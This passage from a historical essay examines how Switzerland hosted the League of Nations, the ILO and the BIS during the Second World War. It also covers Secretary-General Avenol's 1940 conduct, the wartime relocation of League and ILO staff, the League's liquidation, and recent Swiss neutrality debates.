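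The economic half of the bargain lasted until Italy invaded Ethiopia. In the autumn of 1935 Switzerland imposed financial and trade restrictions on Italy, its neighbour, but its arms embargo covered Ethiopia too. It wanted to lift the sanctions on 10 July 1936, five days before the date the other members chose. According to Zala and Perrenoud, Switzerland considered the sanctions ineffective and harmful to its own economy.

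The government also restricted the movements of Ethiopia's exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, who owned a villa in Vevey. In June 1936 it refused to let him live there while his conflict with Italy continued. But it thought it could hardly keep him away from the League if the League's Council wanted him to attend, so it allowed him to come to Geneva as head of his delegation. He could visit no other Swiss city and had to leave when the session ended. Because the League was in Geneva, he got a hearing there that the Swiss government would have preferred to avoid.

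By early 1938 the Swiss government wanted to be free of any duty to take part in League sanctions. The cabinet minute *Neutralité de la Suisse au sein de la Société des Nations* (Dodis, 1994) explains that the government postponed a parliamentary debate because it feared publicity would complicate its negotiations, and that it took its case to the League's Council because the Council had issued the 1920 declaration. On 14 May the Council took note that Switzerland would no longer take part in sanctions in any way, and promised not to ask it to. In return, Switzerland declared that it would remain a full member and keep providing the facilities the League needed to work freely on Swiss territory.

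Full neutrality soon kept the Swiss from supporting even a symbolic measure. In December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The Swiss government regarded expulsion as one of the sanctions in Article 16, so its delegation abstained, though it had prepared a statement of sympathy and admiration for the Finns.

### Swiss demands on the League in wartime

Switzerland first considered withholding money from the League over a staffing dispute. In December 1939 its foreign ministry, the Political Department, suggested delaying the 1940 contribution to press the League's budget commission, which had cut the notice period for dismissed staff to one month. The Swiss wanted four months for their nationals. The department also thought the League could have cut its budget further, but felt that a host should not propose this (Zala and Perrenoud).

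The demands became political after the fall of France. On 15 August 1940 Bonna met Adolfo Costa du Rels, the Bolivian president of the League's Council. According to Edwards (2013), in *The Wartime Experience of the League of Nations, 1939-47*, Bonna told him that the League could stay in Geneva if it worked "inconspicuously" and avoided political activity. He said Switzerland would budget nothing for its 1941 contribution and would not recognize any newly appointed government delegates. He also could not guarantee that League officials and delegates would keep their diplomatic immunity. Withdrawing that immunity would have breached Article 7 of the Covenant and been hard to reconcile with the promise of 1938.

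Bonna assured Costa du Rels that Germany was indifferent to the League and was putting no pressure on Switzerland. Edwards shows that this was misleading. On 6 August Bonna had written to Hans Frölicher, the Swiss minister in Berlin, so that Frölicher could assure the Germans that the League was politically dead and would get no Swiss money in 1941. In June Frölicher had urged his government to leave the League quickly and rely on the friendship of Germany and Italy.

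The ban on political activity had little effect, because the League's Assembly and Council did not meet during the rest of the war anyway. The Swiss government put more effort into making the League less visible. In October 1940 Swiss cinemas played a newsreel that supposedly showed the last League officials leaving Geneva. Switzerland also withdrew stamps with pictures of League buildings after Germany complained.

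The evidence suggests that limits on publications came more from self-censorship than from a Swiss ban. The League kept publishing statistics and health reports from Geneva. But Seán Lester, the Irish diplomat who became acting Secretary-General in 1940, wrote in 1941 that he could not produce a stirring report while his headquarters were in Europe.

Radio was sensitive for a neutral host because the Hague rules forbid belligerents to set up military radio stations on neutral soil. A League station did not belong to a belligerent, but two of the League's leading members, Britain and France, went to war in 1939. A Swiss cabinet minute of August 1919, Dodis' *Errichtung einer radio-telegraphischen Station* (1984), already links plans for a radio-telegraph station to the Paris talks on where to put the League's seat. The League later used radio for harmless purposes such as its weekly bulletin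 on epidemics.

There is only indirect evidence that the Swiss pressed the League to shrink its staff. In an unsent letter, summarized by an archive as *19 July 1940 (2)* (1940), Lester described Secretary-General Joseph Avenol's planned staff cuts as in line with the Swiss government's wishes. But Lester was Avenol's opponent, and Avenol had his own reasons for the cuts. The canton of Geneva did stand to gain if the League closed. According to another summary, *15 August 1940* (1940), the League had only a right to build on its land, so its buildings would pass to the canton.

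Lester also had to work without official contact with the Swiss government, which ignored his offers to make a courtesy visit or exchange letters. In June 1941 an official came to tell him that the government could not reply to his correspondence and would not pay its League contribution for 1942 either. Lester objected that Swiss staff and pensioners were receiving nearly three times as much from the League each year as Switzerland owed it. He did not get permission to call on the foreign minister, discreetly and unofficially, until late 1942 (Edwards).

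### Why Switzerland neither left the League nor expelled it

An internal paper by Swiss officials from April 1941, quoted by Dodis (1997), argued that true neutrality required Switzerland to leave the League, because only Britain and its associates still supported it. But leaving would look anti-British, and Americans might see it as proof that Germany had subdued all of Europe. In June Bonna wrote that Switzerland would have to withdraw if the League were still alive, but could ignore it for the time being because it was practically dead. The League's safety in Geneva therefore depended partly on appearing inactive.

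Expelling the League would also have damaged Switzerland's reputation. The British Foreign Office understood this and refused to spare Switzerland that damage by moving the headquarters, preferring to let the Swiss "incur the odium of asking the secretary-general to go" (Edwards).

Neutrality did not require Switzerland to stop paying its contributions. Portugal and Ireland, also neutral, kept paying theirs, while Sweden, which like Switzerland had close economic ties with Germany, did not. Lester told a Swedish professor that refusing to pay might itself look un-neutral. By November 1944, with Germany losing, the Swiss economics minister wanted to pay the arrears to improve Geneva's chances of hosting at least the non-political parts of a future league (Zala and Perrenoud).

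In return for these humiliations, the League kept a working office in the middle of occupied Europe. The Swiss carried its mail to Lisbon in their lorries and across the Atlantic on their ships. The League's library obtained official German publications through the German consulate in Geneva, and its health section exchanged weekly bulletins with the German authorities. The Permanent Court of International Justice also sat in a neutral country, at The Hague, but the German invasion of May 1940 abruptly stopped its work. Its president and registrar took refuge in Geneva (Edwards).

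### The reported 24-hour warning to the ILO

*Emergency Quarters*, a cable from Geneva printed in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard on 17 April 1939, reported that the Swiss government had told the ILO it must leave Swiss territory within 24 hours if war broke out. The government's reason was that the ILO's presence might compromise Swiss neutrality. The ILO was therefore looking for emergency quarters in central France.

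A Swiss document from the same spring confirms only part of this story. Bonna's *Notice du Chef de la Division des Affaires étrangères du Département politique* records a confidential message that Avenol sent the Swiss government, through a Swiss colleague, about his plans in case of war. Avenol intended to halt all League activity and evacuate most of the foreign staff. The ILO's governing body meant to continue its work in full, but it also planned to move from Geneva to south-west France.

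Bonna mentioned no Swiss order and no deadline. Avenol said the evacuation could take as long as it needed if the belligerents respected Swiss neutrality, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-hour limit on the ILO. The ILO was still in Geneva in the summer of 1940, many months after war began, so Switzerland did not enforce a 24-hour rule. An official may have given an informal warning, or a journalist may have misreported the ILO's own plans as a Swiss ultimatum.

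### Why the BIS had an easier time

The BIS was much closer to the Swiss establishment. Its new chairman, Weber of the Swiss National Bank, took office around the time Lester finally got permission to visit the foreign minister.

The most likely reason is that the BIS, unlike the League, had backers on both sides of the war. Germany, Italy and Japan had left the League, whose Covenant condemned the kind of aggression they practised, but they still had a stake in the BIS. Snubbing the League pleased the powers the Swiss most feared, but harassing the bank would have offended them.

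The BIS was also easier for Switzerland to host than the League. It funded itself from its earnings, so the Swiss parliament did not have to vote it a contribution every year. Its work was also less likely to embarrass a government than a League report on wartime living standards, because it was confidential and few people outside the central banks knew about it.

The BIS was no more impartial than the League's remaining staff in Geneva. It accepted looted gold from Germany, while the League staff collected statistics from both sides. This suggests that Swiss tolerance depended less on an organization's conduct than on which governments would complain about it. Even the BIS could not count on help from Switzerland once Germany was close to defeat, when the Swiss authorities refused to let in the Konstanz gold.

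### Swiss neutrality since 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Switzerland decided to adopt the European Union's sanctions against Russia. This policy resembles the differential neutrality of 1920, under which Switzerland took part in economic measures but not military ones. The main difference is that Switzerland had a duty to apply the League's sanctions, but chose to adopt the EU's even though it is not a member.

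Russia no longer accepts Switzerland as neutral, and in August 2022 its foreign ministry gave that as its reason for rejecting a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. The dispute also affected the UN's work in Geneva, where a round of UN-backed talks on a Syrian constitution fell through that summer after Russia objected to meeting there. Russia could stop the talks by objecting to the host, without breaching any of the UN's immunities.

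Critics in Switzerland wanted to return to stricter neutrality. Pro Suisse, a group opposed to closer ties with the EU, and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched a popular initiative to define neutrality in the constitution as "perpetual and armed". It would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions through Switzerland. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be attacked. The critics argued that sanctions amount to taking sides, and that Switzerland would be safer and more useful as a mediator if both sides trusted it.

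The Swiss government argued that Switzerland can join in sanctions and work with other countries on security while remaining neutral (Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*). It described sanctions as a way to support the international order, which Russia had violated. On 27 September 2026, 70.1 per cent of voters and every canton rejected the neutrality initiative (Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026)). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that this was not a vote against neutrality and that the government would continue to decide on sanctions case by case (Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026)).

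Because Switzerland decides on sanctions case by case, a state under Swiss sanctions may object to meeting at an organization based in Geneva. The critics are right about that problem, but their initiative might not have removed it. In 1938 Switzerland gave up even the League's own sanctions, a stricter policy than the initiative proposed, and Germany still complained about its stamps.

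## Did the League's own Secretary-General try to hand it to the Axis in 1940?

In the summer of 1940, while the Swiss government was urging the League of Nations to be inconspicuous, the League's Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, was getting rid of most of its staff. His colleagues believed he also wanted to put what remained at the service of Germany and Italy. Gram-Skjoldager treats that charge as fact. The records Edwards has compared support the narrower conclusion that Avenol very probably favoured the idea and offered his loyalty to the French government at Vichy. No one has shown that he approached Germany or Italy.

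### The powers that the Assembly delegated

The League's Covenant gave its Secretary-General little power of his own. He attended meetings of the Assembly and the Council, called the Council together when a member asked, and appointed staff with the Council's approval. Unlike the UN Secretary-General today, he had no right to take political initiatives (Gram-Skjoldager). Avenol, a French economist, became Secretary-General in 1933 after ten years as deputy, and he made the Secretariat more centralized and hierarchical.

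In September 1938, with Europe close to war over Czechoslovakia, the Assembly prepared for a time when it might be unable to meet. It allowed the Secretary-General to take any exceptional administrative or financial measure that seemed necessary, provided the League's Supervisory Commission approved. These measures would have the same force as Assembly decisions and could amend the League's administrative and financial regulations. The director of the ILO received the same power over his own organization. The Commission was a small body that oversaw the budget. The Assembly appointed its members as individuals, not as representatives of governments, and they could decide by majority vote.

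The Assembly renewed these powers in December 1939. They kept the League running by letting it lawfully adopt a budget and cut posts after the Assembly and the Council had stopped meeting. But they also left the Commission as the only body supervising Avenol, and by the summer of 1940 the war had scattered its members. The powers did not extend to politics, so Avenol could not lawfully have allied the League with anyone, but he could reduce it to almost nothing by administrative means.

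### May to August 1940

Avenol had some reason to make cuts. Members were leaving the League and ending their contributions, and in May critics in Paris accused him of extravagance for keeping so many staff when the Assembly and the Council were not expected to meet.

On 15 June, the day after German troops entered Paris, Avenol sent a circular asking all officials who were thinking of leaving Geneva to resign before the end of the month. His deputy, Seán Lester, complained that the text differed from what they had agreed, according to an archive's summary of Lester's diary, *25 June 1940* (1940). On 20 June a Foreign Office minister, R. A. Butler, told Parliament he was confident that Avenol was doing all he could to preserve the Secretariat (Hansard (1940)). The same day, Sir David Kelly, the British envoy in Bern, gave London a very different view. Alexander Loveday, who directed the League's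 economic work, feared that Avenol was trying to dismiss the remaining British experts without the Commission's authority (Edwards).

Kelly and the British consul in Geneva, Harry Livingstone, went to see Avenol on 27 June. Avenol told them that 200 of his employees had nothing to do and that he meant to halve the number. They pointed out that dismissed officials would have to cross a war zone to get home, and would lose their diplomatic immunities just when they most needed them. Avenol vaguely promised an evacuation train. They also urged him to accept Princeton University's offer to house the League's technical staff, which he had turned down. He gave way the next day.

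France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June. On 3 July the British navy attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, and colleagues thought the attack turned Avenol violently against Britain. The next day he wrote to the Vichy foreign minister, Paul Baudouin, to pledge his full support to Marshal Pétain, the head of the government, and to offer to resign if the government wanted him to. On 5 July, according to Lester's diary, he told Marius Viple, a French official at the ILO, that a new France would work with Germany and Italy to keep the British out of Europe. He asked Viple to contact Pierre Laval, a leading Vichy politician, but Viple refused.

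Avenol also sent René Charron, a French economist in the Secretariat, to Vichy with a note that questioned whether France should stay in a League dominated by Britain. The note argued that if France gave notice of withdrawal, it could still influence the League during the two years before it left.

Avenol learned from Baudouin's reply on 13 July that the government would welcome his resignation and expected him to go within about three weeks, once he had settled the succession. He did not announce this, and looked for a way to leave office without losing control. He told senior officials on 16 July that he would cut the staff to 100, from 600 a year earlier (*16 July 1940* (1940)). He wanted Thanassis Aghnides, the Greek Under Secretary-General, to run what remained with restricted powers while he went into semi-retirement. Aghnides refused. Avenol did not tell him that Vichy wanted a resignation,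 and wrongly assured him that the League's treasurer, Seymour Jacklin, agreed with the plan (*19 July 1940 (1)* (1940)).

Lester was the other obstacle. Avenol offered him unlimited holiday on full pay and the chance to get home to Ireland while he still could. Lester stayed, and on 17 July he wrote in his diary, "I am, I think, the core of the resistance" (Moraes 2020, *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice*).

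Avenol finally announced his resignation in the last week of July, with effect from 31 August. He told the member states by telegram that the League's remaining duties no longer justified keeping a high political director (Waikato Times' *League of Nations* (1940)). An Irish diplomat in Geneva reported to Dublin that he had heard the resignation was "finally the result of French instruction" (Cremins (1940), in *Code telegram from Francis T. Cremins to the Department of External Affairs*). Neither account mentions that Avenol had himself offered to resign.

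Avenol then tried to keep some control of the League's money, about £3 million in liquid assets. He proposed that a committee of three, with himself as chairman, should manage the finances after he left, and that the League should pay him 2,000 Swiss francs a month. He also ordered funds in British and American banks to be moved to Switzerland, without giving a reason. Jacklin replied that this would happen over his dead body, and divided the money into earmarked funds that would be harder to draw on (Edwards). By 31 July Avenol was telling colleagues that he would not sit on the committee after all (*31 July 1940 (2)* (1940)).

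In August it was unclear who was in charge of the Secretariat. Avenol had told governments that Lester was acting Secretary-General, but he still decided all major questions without consulting him, as Lester protested on 22 August (*22 August 1940* (1940)). Avenol pressed more officials to resign and proposed winding up the Secretariat entirely on 31 December. Around 21 August he went to Vichy to look for a post. Pétain received him, but Laval twice refused to see him. In a note of 27 August Lester formally reserved his position on everything Avenol did between 26 July and the end of August (UN Archives Geneva (1940)).

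Avenol left the Secretariat on 2 September, and Lester took office as acting Secretary-General the same day. The Supervisory Commission gave its written consent, since the Assembly and the Council could not meet to elect anyone.

### How good is the evidence?

The fullest version of the charge appears in the popular magazine HistoryNet. In its account, Avenol asked Aghnides and then another official, Carlos Pardo, to contact the German consul in Geneva, but both refused. He also tried to reach Rome through Pietro Stoppani, an Italian former official. He then made a hurried trip to Bern, and Lester and others were convinced that he had offered the League to the German and Italian ambassadors there.

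Much of this story comes from Lester's diary, which is detailed and was written at the time, but Lester was Avenol's chief opponent. Avenol had also stopped meeting Lester, his deputy, so Lester often relied on what colleagues told him, especially Aghnides. In 1965 Aghnides warned an oral historian that he had kept no diary and felt a "gnawing uneasiness" about his memory, and he misdated the events to 1941. Edwards therefore prefers Aghnides's papers and his exchanges with British officials during the war.

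The British reports often repeat the same witnesses, so they offer less independent confirmation than they seem to. On 30 June, for example, Livingstone reported that Avenol had given Aghnides the impression that he wanted to lead a new League based on a new order. Livingstone had heard this from Lester. A British official in Washington heard from an American professor, who chaired the ILO's governing body, that Avenol had been in touch with the German consul. It is unclear what the professor's source was.

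Charron is a better witness because he was Avenol's confidant, not his enemy. He told Kelly that Avenol was shocked to learn that Vichy had no interest in offering the League's services to the "New Order", the Axis plan for Europe. This is probably the best evidence that Avenol wanted an Axis-controlled League and told his own government so, but it is a reported conversation. Avenol's note to Vichy instead proposed that France consider leaving the League.

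The Vichy archives, which earlier biographers could not fully use, confirm that Avenol was in contact with the French government. They contain his pledge to Pétain, his offer to resign and a letter of 25 July blaming British influence for the League's decline. They also show that Vichy had not ordered him to destroy the League or hand it to Germany, as some contemporaries thought it had. The government wanted to keep the League as a possible meeting ground with Britain.

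Neither these files nor Avenol's personal papers record any approach to Germany, and Edwards thinks it unlikely that he made one. She worked mainly in British, French, Irish and League archives, so she could have missed a German or Italian record of a meeting. But there is little sign that Germany would have been interested. That autumn a German official, Friedrich Berber, told a Belgian professor that his government wanted to keep the League's institute for intellectual cooperation in Paris, provided it cut all ties with the League. An approach to Italy is harder to rule out. According to a British report, Avenol thought Mussolini might want the League as a counterweight to German military power.

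The claim that Avenol systematically drove out British staff is also unproved. When Kelly asked about it, Jacklin denied it and said that most of the departing British officials were very anxious to go. Avenol did make anti-British remarks, but his circular applied to every nationality.

Avenol exceeded his authority when he tried to dissolve most of the Secretariat on his own decision. The Assembly had delegated its powers so that the League's administrative and technical work would continue, and it had made their use subject to the Supervisory Commission. Despite Lester's pleas, Avenol refused to convene the Commission to consider his resignation or approve a budget for 1941. Edwards does not accept lack of money as an excuse, because the League had already taken steps to cover its shortfall.

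### Avenol's defence

Avenol answered the charges in August 1951, about a year before his death, in an interview with the American writer Stephen Schwebel. He called the story about the German consul "absolutely false" and said he had never had relations with Hitler, or with Mussolini after 1936. He admitted siding with Pétain's government, but said he belonged to the faction opposed to Laval, whom France had executed for treason in 1945. He said he had cut the staff because he did not want idle and useless civil servants to symbolize the League. He also claimed that he had offered to help without pay after his resignation, but Jacklin's report of the 2,000 francs a month contradicts this.

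Avenol's support for Vichy was less damning in July 1940 than it later looked. Vichy was France's legal government, and several of his colleagues also put their own countries first. Lester and the British deputy, Frank Walters, both offered their services to their governments. Jacklin, who had fought Avenol over the money, thought he had acted quite correctly in writing to Vichy.

Historians disagree about what drove Avenol. In *Low treason*, a review of a hostile biography, Wiskemann (1970) had little doubt that he leaned towards Fascist Italy. Moraes argues that he was a different kind of internationalist, who wanted an integrated Europe without Britain or the United States and had suggested the idea at an economic conference some years before. Edwards considers him an opportunist. So did Aghnides, who told Livingstone that Avenol would want to stay on good terms with Britain if the League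 survived, but expected the League to be dead in three months. Avenol's letters fit this view best. Two days after disparaging the British to Baudouin, he telegraphed the British Foreign Secretary to thank him warmly for long years of mutual confidence.

### Why immunity was no help, and what was

The League's immunities protected it from Swiss officials and courts, but not from its own Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol. The League could consent to a search or a lawsuit, and Avenol would presumably have made that decision himself. Immunity would not have stopped a bank from carrying out a properly signed order to move the League's money, just as the BIS's immunity had not prevented the transfer of the Czechoslovak gold in 1939. The officials most likely to resist Avenol risked losing their personal immunities along with their jobs.

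Colleagues who refused to cooperate did more than any rule to frustrate Avenol. Viple would not go to Laval, Aghnides would not act as a figurehead, and Lester would not resign. The refusal of Jacklin, the treasurer, mattered most in practice, because Avenol needed his signature to move the League's funds.

Britain, one of the League's main funders, supported them. Its diplomats challenged Avenol in person over the dismissals, and the Foreign Office sent word to Jacklin that it relied on him to "preserve financial orthodoxy". But Walters had been keeping the Foreign Office informed of Avenol's policies since at least May, and Jacklin was reporting to the British Treasury. Article 100 of the UN Charter later forbade staff to take instructions from governments, and under that rule some of the officials who defended the League's independence might have been in breach.

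The League was also lucky that Vichy wanted Avenol to go. No one in Geneva had the power to dismiss him, and the bodies that had appointed him could not meet. If Baudouin had asked him to stay and run the League in France's interest, his colleagues could have obstructed him but probably not removed him.

The Supervisory Commission did little to restrain Avenol while he refused to convene it, but it gave Lester a legal basis for taking over. Some of its members met in Lisbon that autumn to settle the 1941 budget. Spanish officials had turned Lester back at the frontier, so he gave his approval by telephone from Geneva. The budget allowed the Secretariat about 3.7 million Swiss francs, down from just over 12 million in 1939 (Edwards).

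## What did the League and the ILO save by leaving Geneva?

The League was already dispersing its staff when the Supervisory Commission settled the reduced budget in Lisbon. Between August 1940 and early 1941, its economists moved to Princeton, New Jersey, its drug-control officials to Washington and its Treasury to London, while Lester stayed in Geneva with the remaining staff. The ILO, in which governments, employers and trade unions jointly set labour standards, moved its director and a small staff to Montreal. Both organizations saved expertise they might have lost in Switzerland, but only the ILO still existed at the end of 1947.

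### Who went where

| Group | Wartime base | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| League economists and statisticians | Princeton | Private invitation from three American institutions |
| League drug-control bodies | Washington | Branch office that needed no vote in Congress |
| League Treasury | London | Existing League office in a member state |
| ILO director and core staff | Montreal | Invitation from the Canadian government |
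| Lester and the remaining League staff | Geneva | Existing arrangements with Switzerland |

The historian Jane Mumby estimates that more than 80 per cent of the League Secretariat's officials left their posts after Germany invaded western Europe in May 1940. An account from the time, reposted online as *1940 league of nations* (2013), reports slightly over 100 people still in Geneva, down from a maximum of 700. It puts the 1941 budget 50 to 65 per cent below 1940's.

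The ILO made its first cuts before it moved. It cut its spending by 15 per cent and its staff from 498 to 316, according to *The ILO during World War II*, a summary by the former ILO official Jean Mayer of a long study by the scholar Victor-Yves Ghebali. It did this partly by suspending the contracts of men called up for military service. Only 40 officials, of 18 nationalities, then went to Montreal. Some stayed in Geneva, and others worked from their own countries or from branch offices.

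Before it chose Montreal, the ILO had leased a hotel in Vichy to house 50 officials if Germany invaded Switzerland. But Pétain's government moved to the same town in the summer of 1940, and the ILO's American director, John Winant, cancelled the plan.

### Princeton's private invitation

In June 1940 Princeton University, the Institute for Advanced Study and the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research offered the League's technical staff rent-free offices. Their representatives had first asked US Secretary of State Cordell Hull to pass on the invitation. Hull refused to involve the government but told them they could write to the League themselves, according to Thompson's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, a State Department record. The department regarded the offer as a private matter and did not examine what legal status the staff would have.

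Avenol resisted the offer until late June, and he had a reasonable legal objection. A university could not grant diplomatic protection, and he thought League experts would need official recognition to ask foreign governments for help. Edwards considers these reservations entirely valid.

Avenol therefore asked whether the State Department would issue its own invitation. Hull replied in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Geneva (Tittmann)*, that this would oblige the United States to help maintain an organization it did not belong to. He would not accept that obligation without congressional approval, which he thought impossible to seek at the time. He also doubted that Congress and much of the public would approve of the move, even though the staff concerned did technical work.

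The private arrangement suited both sides. The historian Patricia Clavin, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *The League of Nations at IAS*, credits the Institute's director, Frank Aydelotte, with arranging the move in a presidential election year. Aydelotte obtained private support from the State Department and the White House, and the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the move. This support gave the League's economists no immunity. They came to the United States as guests of three institutions, and their position depended on the government's continued goodwill.

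Their director, Alexander Loveday, left Geneva on 6 August with the first group of his colleagues and their families. Three of them were hurt in a bus crash on the way to Lisbon, where they waited three weeks for a ship.

### Washington and London

The drug-control staff moved more easily. They served bodies including the Permanent Central Opium Board, a panel of eight independent experts that used governments' statistics to watch for suspicious stocks of drugs. One of its members, Herbert May, told the State Department that the League's drug bodies could work better away from Geneva, where mail was delayed and restricted. The department agreed to a branch office, which opened in early 1941. The delegation was small, its work was uncontroversial, and the United States already belonged to many of the drug agreements (Edwards).

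The League moved its Treasury to its London office. In July 1940, while Avenol was trying to keep control of the League's money, British Treasury officials had recommended moving its financial administration out of Switzerland. Under their plan, the Geneva office would run on petty cash and occasional transfers from abroad.

The staff in London had stronger legal protection than those in Princeton, because Britain was a League member and the Covenant obliged it to give League officials diplomatic immunities. The United States had never accepted the Covenant. In practice, moving to London exposed the League's finances to a belligerent government that had overridden the BIS's immunity less than a year before. But Britain wanted the League to survive and had no obvious reason to obstruct its payments.

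### Canada's promise to the ILO

The United States had belonged to the ILO since 1934, and in June 1940 Winant asked Washington to take in some of its staff. In a message to Hull, *The Consul General at Geneva (Tittmann) to the Secretary of State*, he called the ILO "an agency of democracy" and the United States its most powerful member. He offered to cut the group needing a new home to about 60 people, not counting citizens of the Americas.

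Hull refused again. He replied that the ILO had to be independent and autonomous, and that the United States could not guarantee this without Congress. He added that more than half the members of its Governing Body came from countries at war or under German domination. According to Mayer, the Americans expected the Senate to refuse immunity to staff from belligerent countries, who made up half the workforce.

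American membership may even have hurt the ILO's request. The State Department found it easier to shelter a League agency than an organization the United States formally belonged to (Edwards). It could treat the League's economists as guests of someone else, but an ILO headquarters would have immediately raised the question of official status.

Winant set out for Washington to argue his case in person but got only as far as London, where he contacted the Canadian prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King. King let him choose among Canada's universities, and Winant picked McGill because printers in Montreal could handle both English and French. The Canadian government said it was ready to give the ILO its "full status and independence" as an international institution.

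Winant told the member states in August 1940 that the ILO was about to move. He had been unable to get the agreement of the chairman of the workers' group, one of the three groups that governed the ILO. He argued that the move was legal because it was temporary and covered only indispensable staff, while the ILO's official seat stayed in Geneva with a few people to handle liaison and the archives.

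Canada settled the ILO's privileges and immunities in August 1941, after the ILO had worked in Montreal for more than half a year relying on the government's promise. Mayer writes that the settlement caused no difficulty but does not list its terms. *Johnstone v. Ruttle* (1945), a Canadian case of 4 August 1942, concerned the diplomatic immunity of ILO officials and its waiver.

### What the exiles produced

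The Princeton group grew from 11 officials to 35. Clavin credits it with helping to set up the Allied relief agency UNRRA in 1943, drafting plans for the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods, and advancing the trade liberalization that led to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. American officials planned much of the post-war economy and had the League's experts nearby. The same people probably could not have done this work from Geneva, where censors opened the mail and letters often arrived late.

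The Opium Board depended on governments to keep sending it figures, and most did. In a note of May 1943, the British Legation in Bern (1943) told the Swiss foreign ministry that most countries were still meeting their reporting duties at least in part. Only Switzerland, the League's host, had officially refused to send further returns. It cited war conditions, though many countries at war were cooperating more with the Board.

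In North America, the ILO could also hold large political meetings, which the League could not do in Europe. Delegates from 34 countries, eight of them represented by governments in exile, attended its conference in New York in October 1941. A Vichy representative tried and failed to stop a Free French delegate from speaking. The conference gave the ILO a part in planning post-war reconstruction and ended with a White House reception hosted by President Roosevelt.

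Two years later the United States offered to host the next conference. Hull suggested Philadelphia in his telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)* (1943), and Roosevelt approved. Delegates met there in May 1944 and unanimously adopted a declaration of the ILO's aims that later became part of its constitution. The ILO also sent three Czech specialists to advise 19 countries, mostly in Latin America, on social security.

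Mayer reports that the ILO doubled its number of publications during the war while the League's fell by 90 per cent. These figures measure publications rather than influence, and they might not include a memorandum that Loveday's staff wrote for the planners of a new monetary system.

The Secretariat in Geneva kept the work that was hardest to move or least useful to the Allies. It remained formally responsible for registering treaties and for League mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories that members governed under League supervision. Its health staff stayed too, although they later opened a small branch in the United States. Lester's office preserved the League's legal existence, with an acting Secretary-General, a budget and a building, until the members could meet again.

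### The price of the new hosts

Both organizations had to avoid offending Germany while they were in Switzerland, and after moving to North America they depended on the Allies instead. About three-quarters of the ILO's money came from the British Commonwealth, the United States, India and China. Mayer counts the ILO's commitment to the Allied cause among the reasons for its success, and it is hard to imagine Canada hosting it without that commitment.

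Canada had been at war with Germany since September 1939, and Vichy opposed letting French officials go to any belligerent country. The French members of the ILO party therefore had to stay behind, at least for a time, when their colleagues took the train from New York to Montreal. No Canadian grant of immunity could have solved this problem, because the obstacle was the officials' own government.

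The ILO also lost two-thirds of its usual field of action, shifted its attention from Europe to the Americas and stopped adopting new labour standards. In early 1941 Roosevelt made the ILO's director, Winant, ambassador to Britain. Winant's deputy, the Irishman Edward Phelan, took over without a meeting of the Governing Body, which was too difficult to arrange.

The League's economists faced a different risk. Their most important reader was the United States government, which was not a member of the League and had declined to recognize their office. Clavin describes no American interference in their work. But they had no headquarters agreement to rely on if relations soured, and the United States did not pass its general law on the immunities of international organizations until the end of 1945.

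### The League's liquidation

By 1942–43 it was clear that the Allies would create a new organization rather than revive the League. Delegates of the League's 35 remaining member governments met in Geneva from 8 to 18 April 1946 and voted to dissolve it. From 19 April it existed only so that a nine-member Board of Liquidation could wind up its affairs.

The United Nations paid more than 46 million Swiss francs for the League's remaining fixed assets, mainly its headquarters, the Palais des Nations. In August and September 1946 the UN and its agencies also took over the economic, health and drug-control services. Most officials in these services became UN officials, and many kept the same desks. The League had 20 employees at the start of 1947, and the last three finished work on 25 October (Mumby).

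The League was in a lawsuit with the US Treasury over tax. When it became clear that the Secretariat would close before the case ended, the Board appointed Percy Watterson, who had looked after the League's finances in Princeton during the war, as the League's trustee and liquidating agent. He sent the members a final communication in January 1948, once the business was over.

Mumby does not record which tax was in dispute or who won. The dispute would fit the weak legal position of League staff in the United States, but it may not have arisen from the move to Princeton, because the League had also kept money in New York before the war. The League, which the United States had never joined, was still arguing with the American tax authorities after it had given up its headquarters.

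### Why the ILO survived

Relocation better explains why an organization's work survived than whether the organization itself did. The League's economists did well in Princeton, but the UN still absorbed them. The ILO moved its director as well as its experts and could hold conferences across the Atlantic, where delegates gave it new tasks and a new statement of purpose. The League's Assembly did not meet between December 1939 and April 1946, so members had no comparable chance to renew the League.

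American membership probably mattered more. It brought the ILO money, a president willing to host delegates, and a powerful government with a stake in its future, although it did not get the ILO a home in the United States in 1940. Neither of the two strongest post-war powers backed the League, since the United States had never joined and the League had expelled the Soviet Union. But Soviet hostility alone was not enough to end an organization. Moscow also opposed making the ILO a UN specialized agency, because it disliked giving employers and unions a vote, but lost.

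The ILO differed from the League in that nobody was building a replacement for it. The UN took over the League's central task of keeping the peace and had no use for a second assembly and council. But it could bring in the ILO whole, and in 1946 the ILO became its first specialized agency, according to ICAO. The technical nature of the ILO's work is a less convincing explanation for its survival, because the League's economic, health and drug services were at least as technical, and Winant had presented the ILO to Washington in openly political terms.

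The ILO's legal status in Switzerland rested on the League's arrangements of 1921 and 1926, which would end with the League, so the ILO needed its own. It signed an agreement with the Swiss authorities on 11 March 1946, five weeks before the League's members voted to dissolve the League. The ILO moved its headquarters back to Geneva in 1948.

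## How did the Soviet Union replace the Danube commissions in 1948?

Unlike the League of Nations, whose members voted to dissolve it, two organizations that managed navigation on the Danube ended over the protests of some of their members. In August 1948 the Soviet Union and six other states signed a convention in Belgrade that created a new Danube Commission, and a protocol that declared the treaties governing the older bodies no longer in force. Britain and France, which had helped to run the lower river since 1856, objected that nobody could end those treaties without their consent. They had a good legal case, but the Soviet Union controlled most of the river.

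### A river authority with the powers of a state

The great powers created the European Commission of the Danube in the 1856 treaty that ended the Crimean War, and gave it two years to clear the sand from the river's mouths. They kept extending its term, and from 1878 it worked completely independently of Romania, on whose territory it operated (Ardeleanu 2020, *The European Commission of the Danube, 1856–1948*). It governed the maritime Danube, the last 170 kilometres of the river from Brăila to the Black Sea, which seagoing ships could navigate.

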